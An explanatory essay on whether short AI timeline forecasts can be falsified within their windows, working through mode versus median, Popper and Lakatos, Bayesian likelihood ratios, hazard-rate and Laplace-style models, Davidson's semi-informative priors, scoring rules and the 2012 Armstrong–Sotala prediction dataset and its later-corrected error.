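# Can short AI timeline forecasts be falsified within their own forecast window?

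## What do short AI timeline forecasts claim, and why are they called unfalsifiable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, though forecasters' definitions vary. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. A timeline is considered short if it gives a large probability of arrival within about five years. Several well-known forecasters have held short timelines since the early 2020s, and 2027, one of the years they named most often, is about to begin.

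Critics complain that short AI timeline forecasts cannot fail, because forecasters meet each delay with a later date or a new definition. Defenders reply that skeptics change their own tests whenever an AI system passes one. Both complaints concern falsification, which means observing something that a claim rules out or makes very unlikely. The forecast window runs from the day someone makes a forecast to the date it names. A refutation that comes only after the window closes may be too late for anyone who had to act on the forecast.

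### Kinds of forecast

People who say "AGI by 2027" can mean quite different things. The simplest version is a point prediction, which names an event and a year. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made one in October 2026 that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists it among nine predictions that Benaich will grade in 2027. The prediction includes no probability and no definition of AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks what anyone will grade it against.

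A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over many possible dates. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one for the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than one year, 50% on less than four years and 75% on less than ten.

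A scenario is a story about one way things could go. The best-known example is AI 2027, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted roughly this description in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He said that many of the events are individually unlikely, but that on the most important points the group tried to describe what they thought most probable. Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, suggests a looser reading in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

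Finally, companies set goals, such as OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a goal that it expects to miss, so a missed goal is evidence about the company's progress but little evidence about what its managers believed.

### Median and mode

Much of the quarrel over missed dates comes from two summary figures that readers confuse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the group behind the scenario, defines both. The modal year, or mode, is the single year in which the forecaster thinks arrival most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the thing has arrived. The two can lie years apart. Take an invented forecaster who writes down these chances at the start of 2026:

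| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 82% |
| After 2035, or never | 18% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability passes 50% only during 2029, so the median is 2029. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed, since AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that it ends without AGI.

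In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 authors had pushed back their dates. The AI Futures Project objected that the articles had compared an old mode with new medians, a comparison that makes the delay look longer than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did tell readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The word "delays" was fair, since the medians had moved later too.

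### The charge

The strongest version of the charge against short timelines is that no outcome can prove them wrong. A forecaster attracts attention by naming a year for AGI, then names a later one when that year approaches without AGI. Nobody has to admit a failure, because the first year was only ever "most likely". The milestone's name also changes, from AGI to a "superhuman coder" to an "Automated Coder", so readers can't directly compare the old forecast with the new one. Each date also comes from a probability distribution with a tail long enough to cover anything that might happen in the next twenty years. The forecaster can claim to have been right if AGI arrives in 2027, and if it hasn't arrived by 2036, can point out that the forecast gave that outcome an 18% chance.

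Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, focuses on the forecast's dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had come to think AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Marcus is galled that the forecast had already been influential by then. He writes that people in Washington had echoed its talking points, and that such material is practically marketing for companies that raise money on the belief that AGI is imminent.

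Marcus, though, thinks the forecast failed, which is not quite the same as calling it unfalsifiable. A claim cannot both have failed and have been unable to fail, so critics who make both complaints are usually talking about different claims. The public heard a point prediction, which can fail outright. When it does, the forecaster falls back on the probability distribution, which no single date can refute. Whether that is honest depends on whether readers could see the distribution from the start. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

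Some of the shift to later dates is also arithmetic. Suppose the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2027 without AGI and learns nothing else relevant. Removing the 30% assigned to 2026 and 2027 leaves 70%. Half of that is 35%, which is the probability originally assigned to 2028 through 2030. The median therefore moves from 2029 to the end of 2030, even though the forecaster's views about how AI develops have not changed. A later date alone does not show that a forecaster did anything wrong. A forecaster whose date repeatedly moves a full year later for every year that passes has much more to explain.

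### The mirror charge

Skeptics face a similar accusation. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to be able to think before it could play chess. Once programmers had built decent chess programs, skeptics said that chess had never required thinking. They can make the same argument after each new achievement, so that "real" intelligence is always whatever machines cannot do yet. A skeptic who argues this way can sound rigorous without ever naming an achievement that would change his mind.

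Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the best defence of the skeptics. Chess once looked like a good test of general intelligence because the only known chess players were people, who have general intelligence. Programs then won by methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. On this account, the skeptics learned that chess was a poor test and were right to drop it. I find no fault with this argument as it applies to chess.

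But people can use the same defence after a machine passes any test, even one that did measure what it was meant to.

Recent forecasting records give some support to the mirror charge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and for the most part only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. Todd had already taken a side, arguing in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow. His result concerns the speed of progress and does not show that any predicted date for AGI is correct.

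Some skeptics do make predictions that could be proved wrong. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, says that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and reports that, by his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. Lunt published *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he had imagined himself gloating at Christmas 2027 and realized that being right would not count unless he had registered the prediction. Another post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, makes a claim in its title that can be checked on that date, but the full title adds that AGI "will still not be imminent", which can't be checked then.

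A forecast that AGI won't arrive before a given date is easier to refute than a forecast that it will. "No AGI before 2030" is refuted as soon as AGI exists, but "AGI before 2030" can't strictly be refuted until 2030 begins, even if progress is slow until then.

### What Popper asked for

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to separate science from its imitations. Symmetry's *falsifiability and physics* summarizes his requirement that a scientific idea make testable predictions and be discarded if they prove false. He thought Freudian psychology and Stalinist history, among others, failed this test because they were vague or flexible enough to fit any evidence.

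The concept of AGI is neither falsifiable nor unfalsifiable, because it is a description and makes no prediction until someone attaches a date and a test to it. No outcome would contradict "AGI is coming soon", but "A publicly verified AGI, by this definition, will exist by the end of 2027" would be false if no such system had been verified by then. Earlier claims of this second form have already failed.

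Popper's falsifiability criterion is hard to apply to probabilities. A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is compatible with AGI arriving by then and with it not arriving, just as a 30% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. Popper knew of this difficulty and proposed that scientists treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory had forbidden them. His proposal helps with long series of coin tosses, but not much with a single event to which the forecaster gave a probability of 30% or 18%, where the evidence can only shift belief by degrees.

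His test also doesn't pick out good forecasts, since "AGI by next Friday" passes it easily. The philosopher John Norton complains in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that falsifiability is "attained too cheaply". He also gives an opposite example. For most of the history of atomism, its proponents had to assure everyone that atoms existed while holding that they were far too small to detect, which was a real weakness in the theory even though it was true.

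### Hard to test is not the same as false

People have debated this point at length in online arguments about AI risk, mostly about predictions of catastrophe. One argument is that unfalsifiability cannot count against a claim, because if nothing could refute the claim, nothing could refute its denial, and both would be equally suspect. This works when no observation bears on the matter either way. It does not work for "AGI will arrive someday", because no observation can refute that claim, but the arrival of AGI would refute its denial, "AGI will never arrive". A more modest rule that survives the objection is to be suspicious of anyone who is very confident in a claim that is hard to test.

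Another dispute is over whether forecasters should give the public predictions that can be checked before the deadline. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. But a forecast can be reliable without such intermediate predictions. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is practically certain to decay within the hour, even though nobody can predict the exact second. Short timelines are more like the asteroid forecast when forecasters derive them from trends in what AI systems can do, because a trend implies intermediate results that can be checked.

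Probability theory also implies that a strong result should raise a forecaster's confidence only if a weak one would have lowered it. So anyone who cites a new AI system as evidence for a short timeline has admitted that the timeline can be partly tested within its window.

### Lakatos and the revision of theories

Scientists seldom abandon a theory over one bad result, and they are right not to, according to an article in Scientific American, because what matters is the preponderance of evidence. But if supporters may always revise a theory to fit bad results, it is no more testable than a theory that rules nothing out. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of the generation after Popper, proposed judging the revisions. He called a series of revisions progressive if the revised theory made new predictions and some of them came true, and degenerating if the revisions only protected the theory from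 facts already known to contradict it.

Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever confirmed. Both proposals defended Newton's theory against a conflicting observation, but they also gave astronomers a place to look. If Vulcan's supporters had kept moving its predicted position to wherever nobody was looking, the proposal would have done nothing except protect the theory.

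A forecaster who moves a date is repairing a theory in the same way. Popper's demand and Lakatos's distinction together suggest four things to ask about any such revision, whether the date moves later or earlier:

1. Did the forecaster announce it?
2. Did the forecaster concede that the earlier forecast was wrong?
3. Did the forecaster keep the same milestone?
4. Did the new version make a fresh prediction that someone could test?

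If a forecaster changes a forecast without saying so, readers can't tell that the original claim could have been proven wrong. A forecaster whose median has moved only because time has passed may have nothing to concede, but one who has changed his mind about the pace of progress does. For example, in July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two AI benchmarks, and he put his AGI median at about 2050, compared with about 2060 a year earlier.

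The State of AI Report shows why the milestone matters. In 2023 it made a prediction about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running AI models. It scores this prediction as a hit, with a note beside the score that the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". The report deserves credit for disclosing the change, but the broader wording made the prediction easier to fulfil.

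The demand that a revised forecast make a new prediction is the hardest to meet. Changing "AGI in 2027" to "AGI in 2030" technically makes a new testable claim, but nothing can strictly refute it for another three years. A revision is more credible if it also specifies what AI systems should be able to do next year and what result would lead the forecaster to delay the date again.

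## What does a missed date show when the forecast was a probability?

How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and forecaster B gives it 5%. If AGI arrives by then, A gave the event ten times the probability that B did. This is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If AGI does not arrive, the ratio favors B, but it is only 1.9, because B gave that outcome 95% and A gave it 50%.

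Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by these ratios. An onlooker who trusts A and B equally starts at even odds. Arrival would move the odds to 10 to 1 in A's favour, which is a probability of 91%. Non-arrival by the end of 2028 would not refute A, because it would move the odds to only 1.9 to 1 in B's favour, leaving a 34% probability on A's view.

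If A had said 90% instead, non-arrival would favour B by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1, and the onlooker's belief in A's view would fall below 10%. Higher confidence makes a forecast more testable because a miss counts more heavily against it. Someone who says that AGI will "probably" come by 2028 could mean 55% or 95%. Compared with B's forecast, a miss would count 2.1 to 1 against a forecast of 55% and 19 to 1 against one of 95%.

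This rule favours whoever hedges, whether or not they believe in short timelines. When A says 50%, B takes the larger risk by putting 95% on a single outcome.

Evidence from years without AGI also builds up slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, and a second gives it 1%. Each year without AGI favours the second forecaster by 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16 to 1. Fifteen such years together would favour the second by about 10 to 1, while AGI's arrival in any one of those years would favour the first by 15 to 1.

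In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as giving transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilization dramatically, a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 without transformative AI. That outcome would favor a skeptic who had said 5% over Kokotajlo by 0.95/0.72, or about 1.3 to 1. This would be only weak evidence against his forecast, even though the public associates him with 2027. If transformative AI did arrive during the term, the outcome would favor Kokotajlo over the skeptic by 5.6 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 for a forecaster who had said 90%.

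### How far should an uneventful year move the date?

The invented forecaster's median moved from 2029 to the end of 2030 only because time had passed without AGI. How far a median should move in an uneventful year depends on the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet. Three simple models give different answers.

In the uniform model, AGI is certain to arrive within ten years and every moment is equally likely, so the median is five years away. After a year without AGI, nine years remain and the median is four and a half years away. That is five and a half years from the start, half a year later than the original median. The hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then, rises from 10% in the first year to 100% in the last.

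In the constant-hazard model, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The probability of getting through *t* years without AGI is 0.85 to the power *t*, which falls to one half at about 4.3 years. The same calculation applies a year later, so the forecaster can honestly say "about four years away" every year, even though the forecast date moves a full year later each time. The model therefore predicts the pattern that critics mock, in which AGI is always the same number of years away.

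The third model is for someone who does not know the hazard rate. It comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident an observer should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the outset every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The probability that the next *k* trials all fail is a product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels:

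(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

This equals one half when *k* is *n* + 1, so the median wait is *n* + 1 years. Another year of failure makes the median wait one year longer and starts it one year later, so the median date moves two years later.

| Model | Median wait now | Median wait after one uneventful year | Movement of the date |
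|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over ten years | 5 years | 4.5 years | half a year |
| Constant hazard of 15% | 4.3 years | 4.3 years | one year |
| Laplace's rule after four failures | 5 years | 6 years | two years |

All three forecasters, acting in good faith, first forecast AGI in four or five years and then announce a later date the following year.

A forecast date that keeps moving later can still show a mismatch between a forecaster's dates and his reasons. Under a constant hazard rate, a year of research brings AGI no closer. But someone who expects AGI soon because AI systems are improving along a steady trend believes that each year of progress does bring it closer. His hazard rate should rise, and his date should move later by less than a year each year. If it moves by a full year every time, either progress has been slower than he expected or he never relied on the trend as much as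 he said.

A commenter on Ord's essay gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. That adds 10 percentage points a year, the same pace as the uniform model. If the first two and a half years pass without the event, the chance of it happening in the next two and a half rises from 25% to 33%.

A forecaster who keeps the same median date after a year in which the event didn't happen has changed her view. The passage of time by itself can only move the median later, so something else, such as faster progress than she expected, must have moved it earlier.

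### Losing hope while expecting it sooner

The uniform model assumed that AGI was certain to arrive within the window. Few forecasters believe that, and dropping the assumption has an odd effect. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains it with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. If you open four drawers and find nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

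A geneticist told Falk and colleagues about a morning when he was expecting a call from his dean between ten and eleven. He was using ether to put bottles of flies to sleep so he could inspect them, and an interruption would let the flies wake up and escape. As time passed, he rightly thought it less and less likely that the dean would call, and he was also right to grow more nervous about starting each new bottle.

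If the drawers are years, the forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI within eight years, spread evenly, and a 20% chance of later or never. Her median starts at five years and slips by half a year with each uneventful year, reaching the end of the window after six. After a seventh, only a third of her probability is left inside the window, and her median moves past it. She has followed the distribution she wrote down at the start, though to an outsider she seems to have made small excuses for six years and then given up. By then, her probability of AGI within the next twelve months is the highest it has been, even though her probability of AGI within the window is the lowest.

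Critics can check a story like this only if the forecaster published the whole distribution. They can then calculate how far the passage of time alone should have moved the date and ask her to account for the rest. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the median falls in the middle of 2031 if each term's probability is spread evenly across the term. If January 2029 arrived without transformative AI, the median would move to the spring of 2033 even if none of his other views changed.

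### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to apply Laplace's idea to AGI. A prior is a probability held before considering some body of evidence. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and had since received only annual updates on the resources going into the field and the news that AGI did not exist yet.

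Under Laplace's rule, sixty-four years of failure to build AGI up to 2020 imply a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the rule's starting probabilities are too high. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is implausibly high for an ambitious scientific project. The rule's estimates also depend on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%.

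His replacement has four inputs: the year when trials begin, the definition of a trial, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures lower the chance of success. If the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the next trial has a 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*) chance. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

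Davidson's central choice for the chance of success in the first one-year trial is 1/300, with one virtual success. After 64 years of failure, the yearly chance falls only to 1/364. He therefore concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 because of these failures must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

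Under the formula, with one virtual success and yearly trials, the median wait after *n* failures is *N* + *n* − 1 years. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median date two years later, whether AGI looked easy or hard at the start. With half a virtual success, the bottom of the range Davidson prefers, the date moves by about four years. As the number of virtual successes grows, the shift shrinks towards one year, which is the constant-hazard case, but never falls below it, because the framework doesn't include a date by which AGI will probably have arrived. By this standard, a forecaster who moves his date one year later each year is, if anything, moving it too little.

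Few short-timeline forecasters reason this way, and Davidson did not intend the framework as a complete forecast. It leaves out evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI, which he admits some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the framework's near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. After five more years of progress, the same omission could make them too low.

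Davidson also tried counting trials in other ways. His central inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 with yearly trials, 8% when trials are counted by growth in the number of researcher-years, and 15% when they are counted by growth in computing power. The last two are higher because he expected both quantities to grow fast, so each year would contain many trials. By the same reasoning, a year of very fast growth without AGI should count as several failures, and should be stronger evidence against a short timeline than a year of slower growth without AGI. His overall estimate, which mixes several versions and begins with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

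Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) presents the framework in diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy calls the framework useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones. Davidson concedes that the trials are unrealistic but argues that his results come from the inputs he chose. He compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, and after a few decades the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. This comparison answers much of the worry about trials, but it doesn't justify the choice of 1/300, which he calls highly subjective and which affects the result more than any other input.

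### What may not drift

Probability theory does limit how a forecast may move over time, but the limit applies to probabilities and not to median dates. Under a rule known as conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing some piece of evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*:

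P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Suppose that at the end of 2026 forecaster A splits his 50% probability of AGI by the end of 2028 into 20% for 2027 and 30% for 2028. If AGI arrives in 2027, his probability rises to 100%. If it doesn't, his probability falls to 30/80, or 37.5%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%, the same as his original probability.

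Forecasters can follow this rule and still predict which direction they will probably update, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). People often oversimplify the rule. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a post comparing the successive forecasts of well-known forecasters, wrongly says that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." (Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.) Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. A 1% chance of a collapse to zero balances the 99% chance of a small gain. In the same way, A can be 80% sure at the end of 2026 that his probability for 2028 will be lower in a year's time, but he shouldn't expect it to be lower on average.

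A median date can drift later year after year because the outcomes that would balance the drift are those in which AGI has arrived, and nobody revises an AGI forecast after that. For the constant-hazard forecaster, the *mean* arrival time is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years. If AGI does not arrive in the first year, the mean moves to 7.7 years from the start. Counting an arrival in the first year as one year, the average over both outcomes is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 7.7, which is still about 6.7 years, even though the mean moves a full year later in the only outcome where anyone is still making forecasts.

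The distributions a forecaster might hold next year, weighted by their chances, should average to the one she holds today, but their medians need not average to today's median, even when the average includes both branches. The same forecaster's median is 4.3 years away today, but the medians she might hold next year average about four and a half years from today. This can happen because averaging medians does not generally give the median of the averaged distribution. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives a small example of distributions averaging correctly, in which an analyst who is unsure of a success rate imagines running two trials. She gives no successes a 30% chance, one success 40% and two successes 30%. Her distribution after each result would be centred on a success rate of a third, a half or two thirds, respectively. Weighted by their chances, these three distributions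 add up to the one she started with.

Conservation also limits how often a forecaster can expect to change her mind substantially. Carlsmith writes that nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability for something will later grow *x* times larger. He is discussing the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the same arithmetic applies to dates. Forecaster B, at 5% for the end of 2028, should think there is at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 50%. If B expects that one more impressive AI system would take him to 50%, and thinks such a system is fairly likely, his 5% is already too low. Likewise, a believer at 90% should think there is at most a one in five chance of ever dropping to 50%.

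Occasional reversals are also legitimate. Many forecasters in the *Visualization* post moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. One of Carlsmith's commenters calculates the maximum probability of such reversals for a consistent forecaster. A forecast of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a forecast of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling to 20%, so the chance of a single round trip is at most about 58%. Ten round trips in a row have at most about a half-percent chance. The shift later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026 was one round trip, which is unsurprising. If the same people go back and forth every year for a decade, they are probably overreacting to news.

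Correct revisions can still lead away from the truth. Another commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* uses Carlsmith's example of a boat on a river that may have a waterfall ahead. With every mile that passes without a waterfall, the passenger should become less sure that there is one. If the waterfall is at the very end of the river, each revision moves her further from the truth, even though it is correct given what she knows. A forecaster who lengthens his timeline every year could be in the same position.

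### Scoring the forecasters

Forecasting researchers grade probabilities with scoring rules, and two are standard. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. For AGI by the end of 2028 they work out as follows:

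| Stated chance | Brier, AGI arrives | Brier, no AGI | Log score, AGI arrives | Log score, no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier and logarithmic scores by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, but 0.25 if she reports 10% or 50% (lower is better). The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If AGI does not arrive by the forecast date, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.64 higher than one who gave it 50%, because 0.64 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. The two scores differ most in how they treat certainty. A forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens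 gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

A single question about AGI is a poor test of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who said 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives, so her score doesn't measure her skill. If AGI does not arrive, someone who said 0% without thinking scores better than every careful forecaster who gave a higher probability.

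A larger set of questions about nearer events, such as benchmark results or company revenues, provides a much better test, and some forecasters have published and scored such sets. Suppose a believer in fast progress gives each of twenty events a 60% chance and a skeptic gives each 40%. Each event that happens favours the believer by 1.5 to 1, and each one that doesn't favours the skeptic by the same ratio. If fourteen happen and six don't, the overall result favours the believer by 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 to 1. Together, these small disagreements give stronger evidence than the arrival of AGI gave in comparing A and B.

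The multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI progress seldom are. One good year for the leading companies can raise scores on most of the benchmarks together. If all twenty events depend on a single fact, the twenty results provide only as much evidence as one, and the ratio is back to 1.5 to 1. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the average over twenty questions is about as noisy as the average over two independent ones, and asking a hundred questions would barely help. Spreading the questions over several years and different subjects would help more, because that lowers the correlation.

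Even a long and varied list of intermediate predictions doesn't test the forecaster's belief about how those results relate to AGI, for instance that systems with a certain benchmark score are two years away from doing most cognitive work. The results bear on AGI only through such a belief, and a forecaster can predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about the two years.

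## Has human-level AI always been predicted at the same distance?

Critics of AI forecasts often say that human-level AI has been about twenty years away for as long as anyone has been predicting it. They are describing a constant horizon, where the predicted event stays the same number of years away as time passes. A constant horizon would not prove bad faith, because an honest forecaster with a constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern. The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from a 2012 paper, and one of that paper's most quoted findings rested on a mistake.

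### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had compiled it by searching the literature. Most entries had no predicted date, because the database also included plans, scenarios and philosophical arguments, some of them arguing that machines can never think. Only 95 could be counted as predictions of when an AI with roughly human abilities would exist.

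Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a year given a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts, he used the median expert's prediction. Some forecasters had predicted only when AI would reach a level a little below human or far above it. He used their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common and there were few of either.

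These rules are reasonable, but the first can help create a cluster. It turns a forecast of "ten to thirty years" into twenty, a number the forecaster never mentioned. Armstrong also had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" gave a range or a deadline. For a prediction made in 2000, the recorded date would be 2050 if he treated the phrase as a range and 2100 if he treated it as a deadline.

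Thirty-four of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would have landed in a window that wide. The predictions outside that window varied widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up paper, gives a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, even after excluding every date beyond 2100. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had put human-level AI about as far ahead as the others did. But a third of fifteen is only five predictions, so a couple more or fewer in the 16-to-25-year window would make the resemblance look quite different.

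Armstrong and Sotala report the explanation that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because these are close enough to make their work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. The data cannot test this motive, and there are more ordinary explanations. For example, twenty and twenty-five are round numbers, and someone with only a vague idea of when something will happen is more likely to say "twenty years" than "thirteen".

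Armstrong also changed the window after looking at the predictions. He had set out to check a popular stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. The predictions didn't fit that range very well, but they did fit 15 to 25 years, so he reported that range instead. It is fine to report a cluster found this way, but it is weak evidence until a second set of data shows the same cluster.

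A cluster of predictions at one distance also doesn't show that any forecaster moved a date, because the database mostly records single predictions from different people in different decades. Nearly two thirds of them chose a distance outside the cluster. The distances also changed over time. Nobody in the database gave a date more than fifty years away before the 1990s, but several people did later. In the early decades, people who thought AI was a very long way off tended to call it impossible, which left no date to record.

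The cluster is also less relevant to short timelines than critics tend to assume. A forecaster who says in 2025 that AGI will arrive by 2027 lacks the protection of a twenty-year date, because almost everyone who heard the forecast will still be around to check it.

### The spreadsheet error

The finding people repeated most from the 2012 paper was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. In the paper, 34% of the 62 expert predictions and 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions fell in the 16-to-25-year window. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the paper had not actually compared experts with non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

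Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. Her main clue was that the published data had no column for who was an expert. It did label how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by "causal model", "outside view" or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, and Sotala thought someone must have read it as "this person is an expert".

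The "expert" label covered experts who gave a date without reasons, but also non-experts who relied on what experts had told them, so it seems to have meant something other than expertise. Under this definition, an expert who built a model and published it went into the non-expert group. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AGI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups, so the comparison was to some extent between the same people.

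Grace's article includes a replacement count that Armstrong made after sorting the predictors into groups by what they actually did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were about four times as likely as the "others" to put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, and half of the "others" put it more than 75 years ahead. People who think AGI is close have more reason to spend their careers on it, so AGI researchers would look optimistic whether or not they were better forecasters. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

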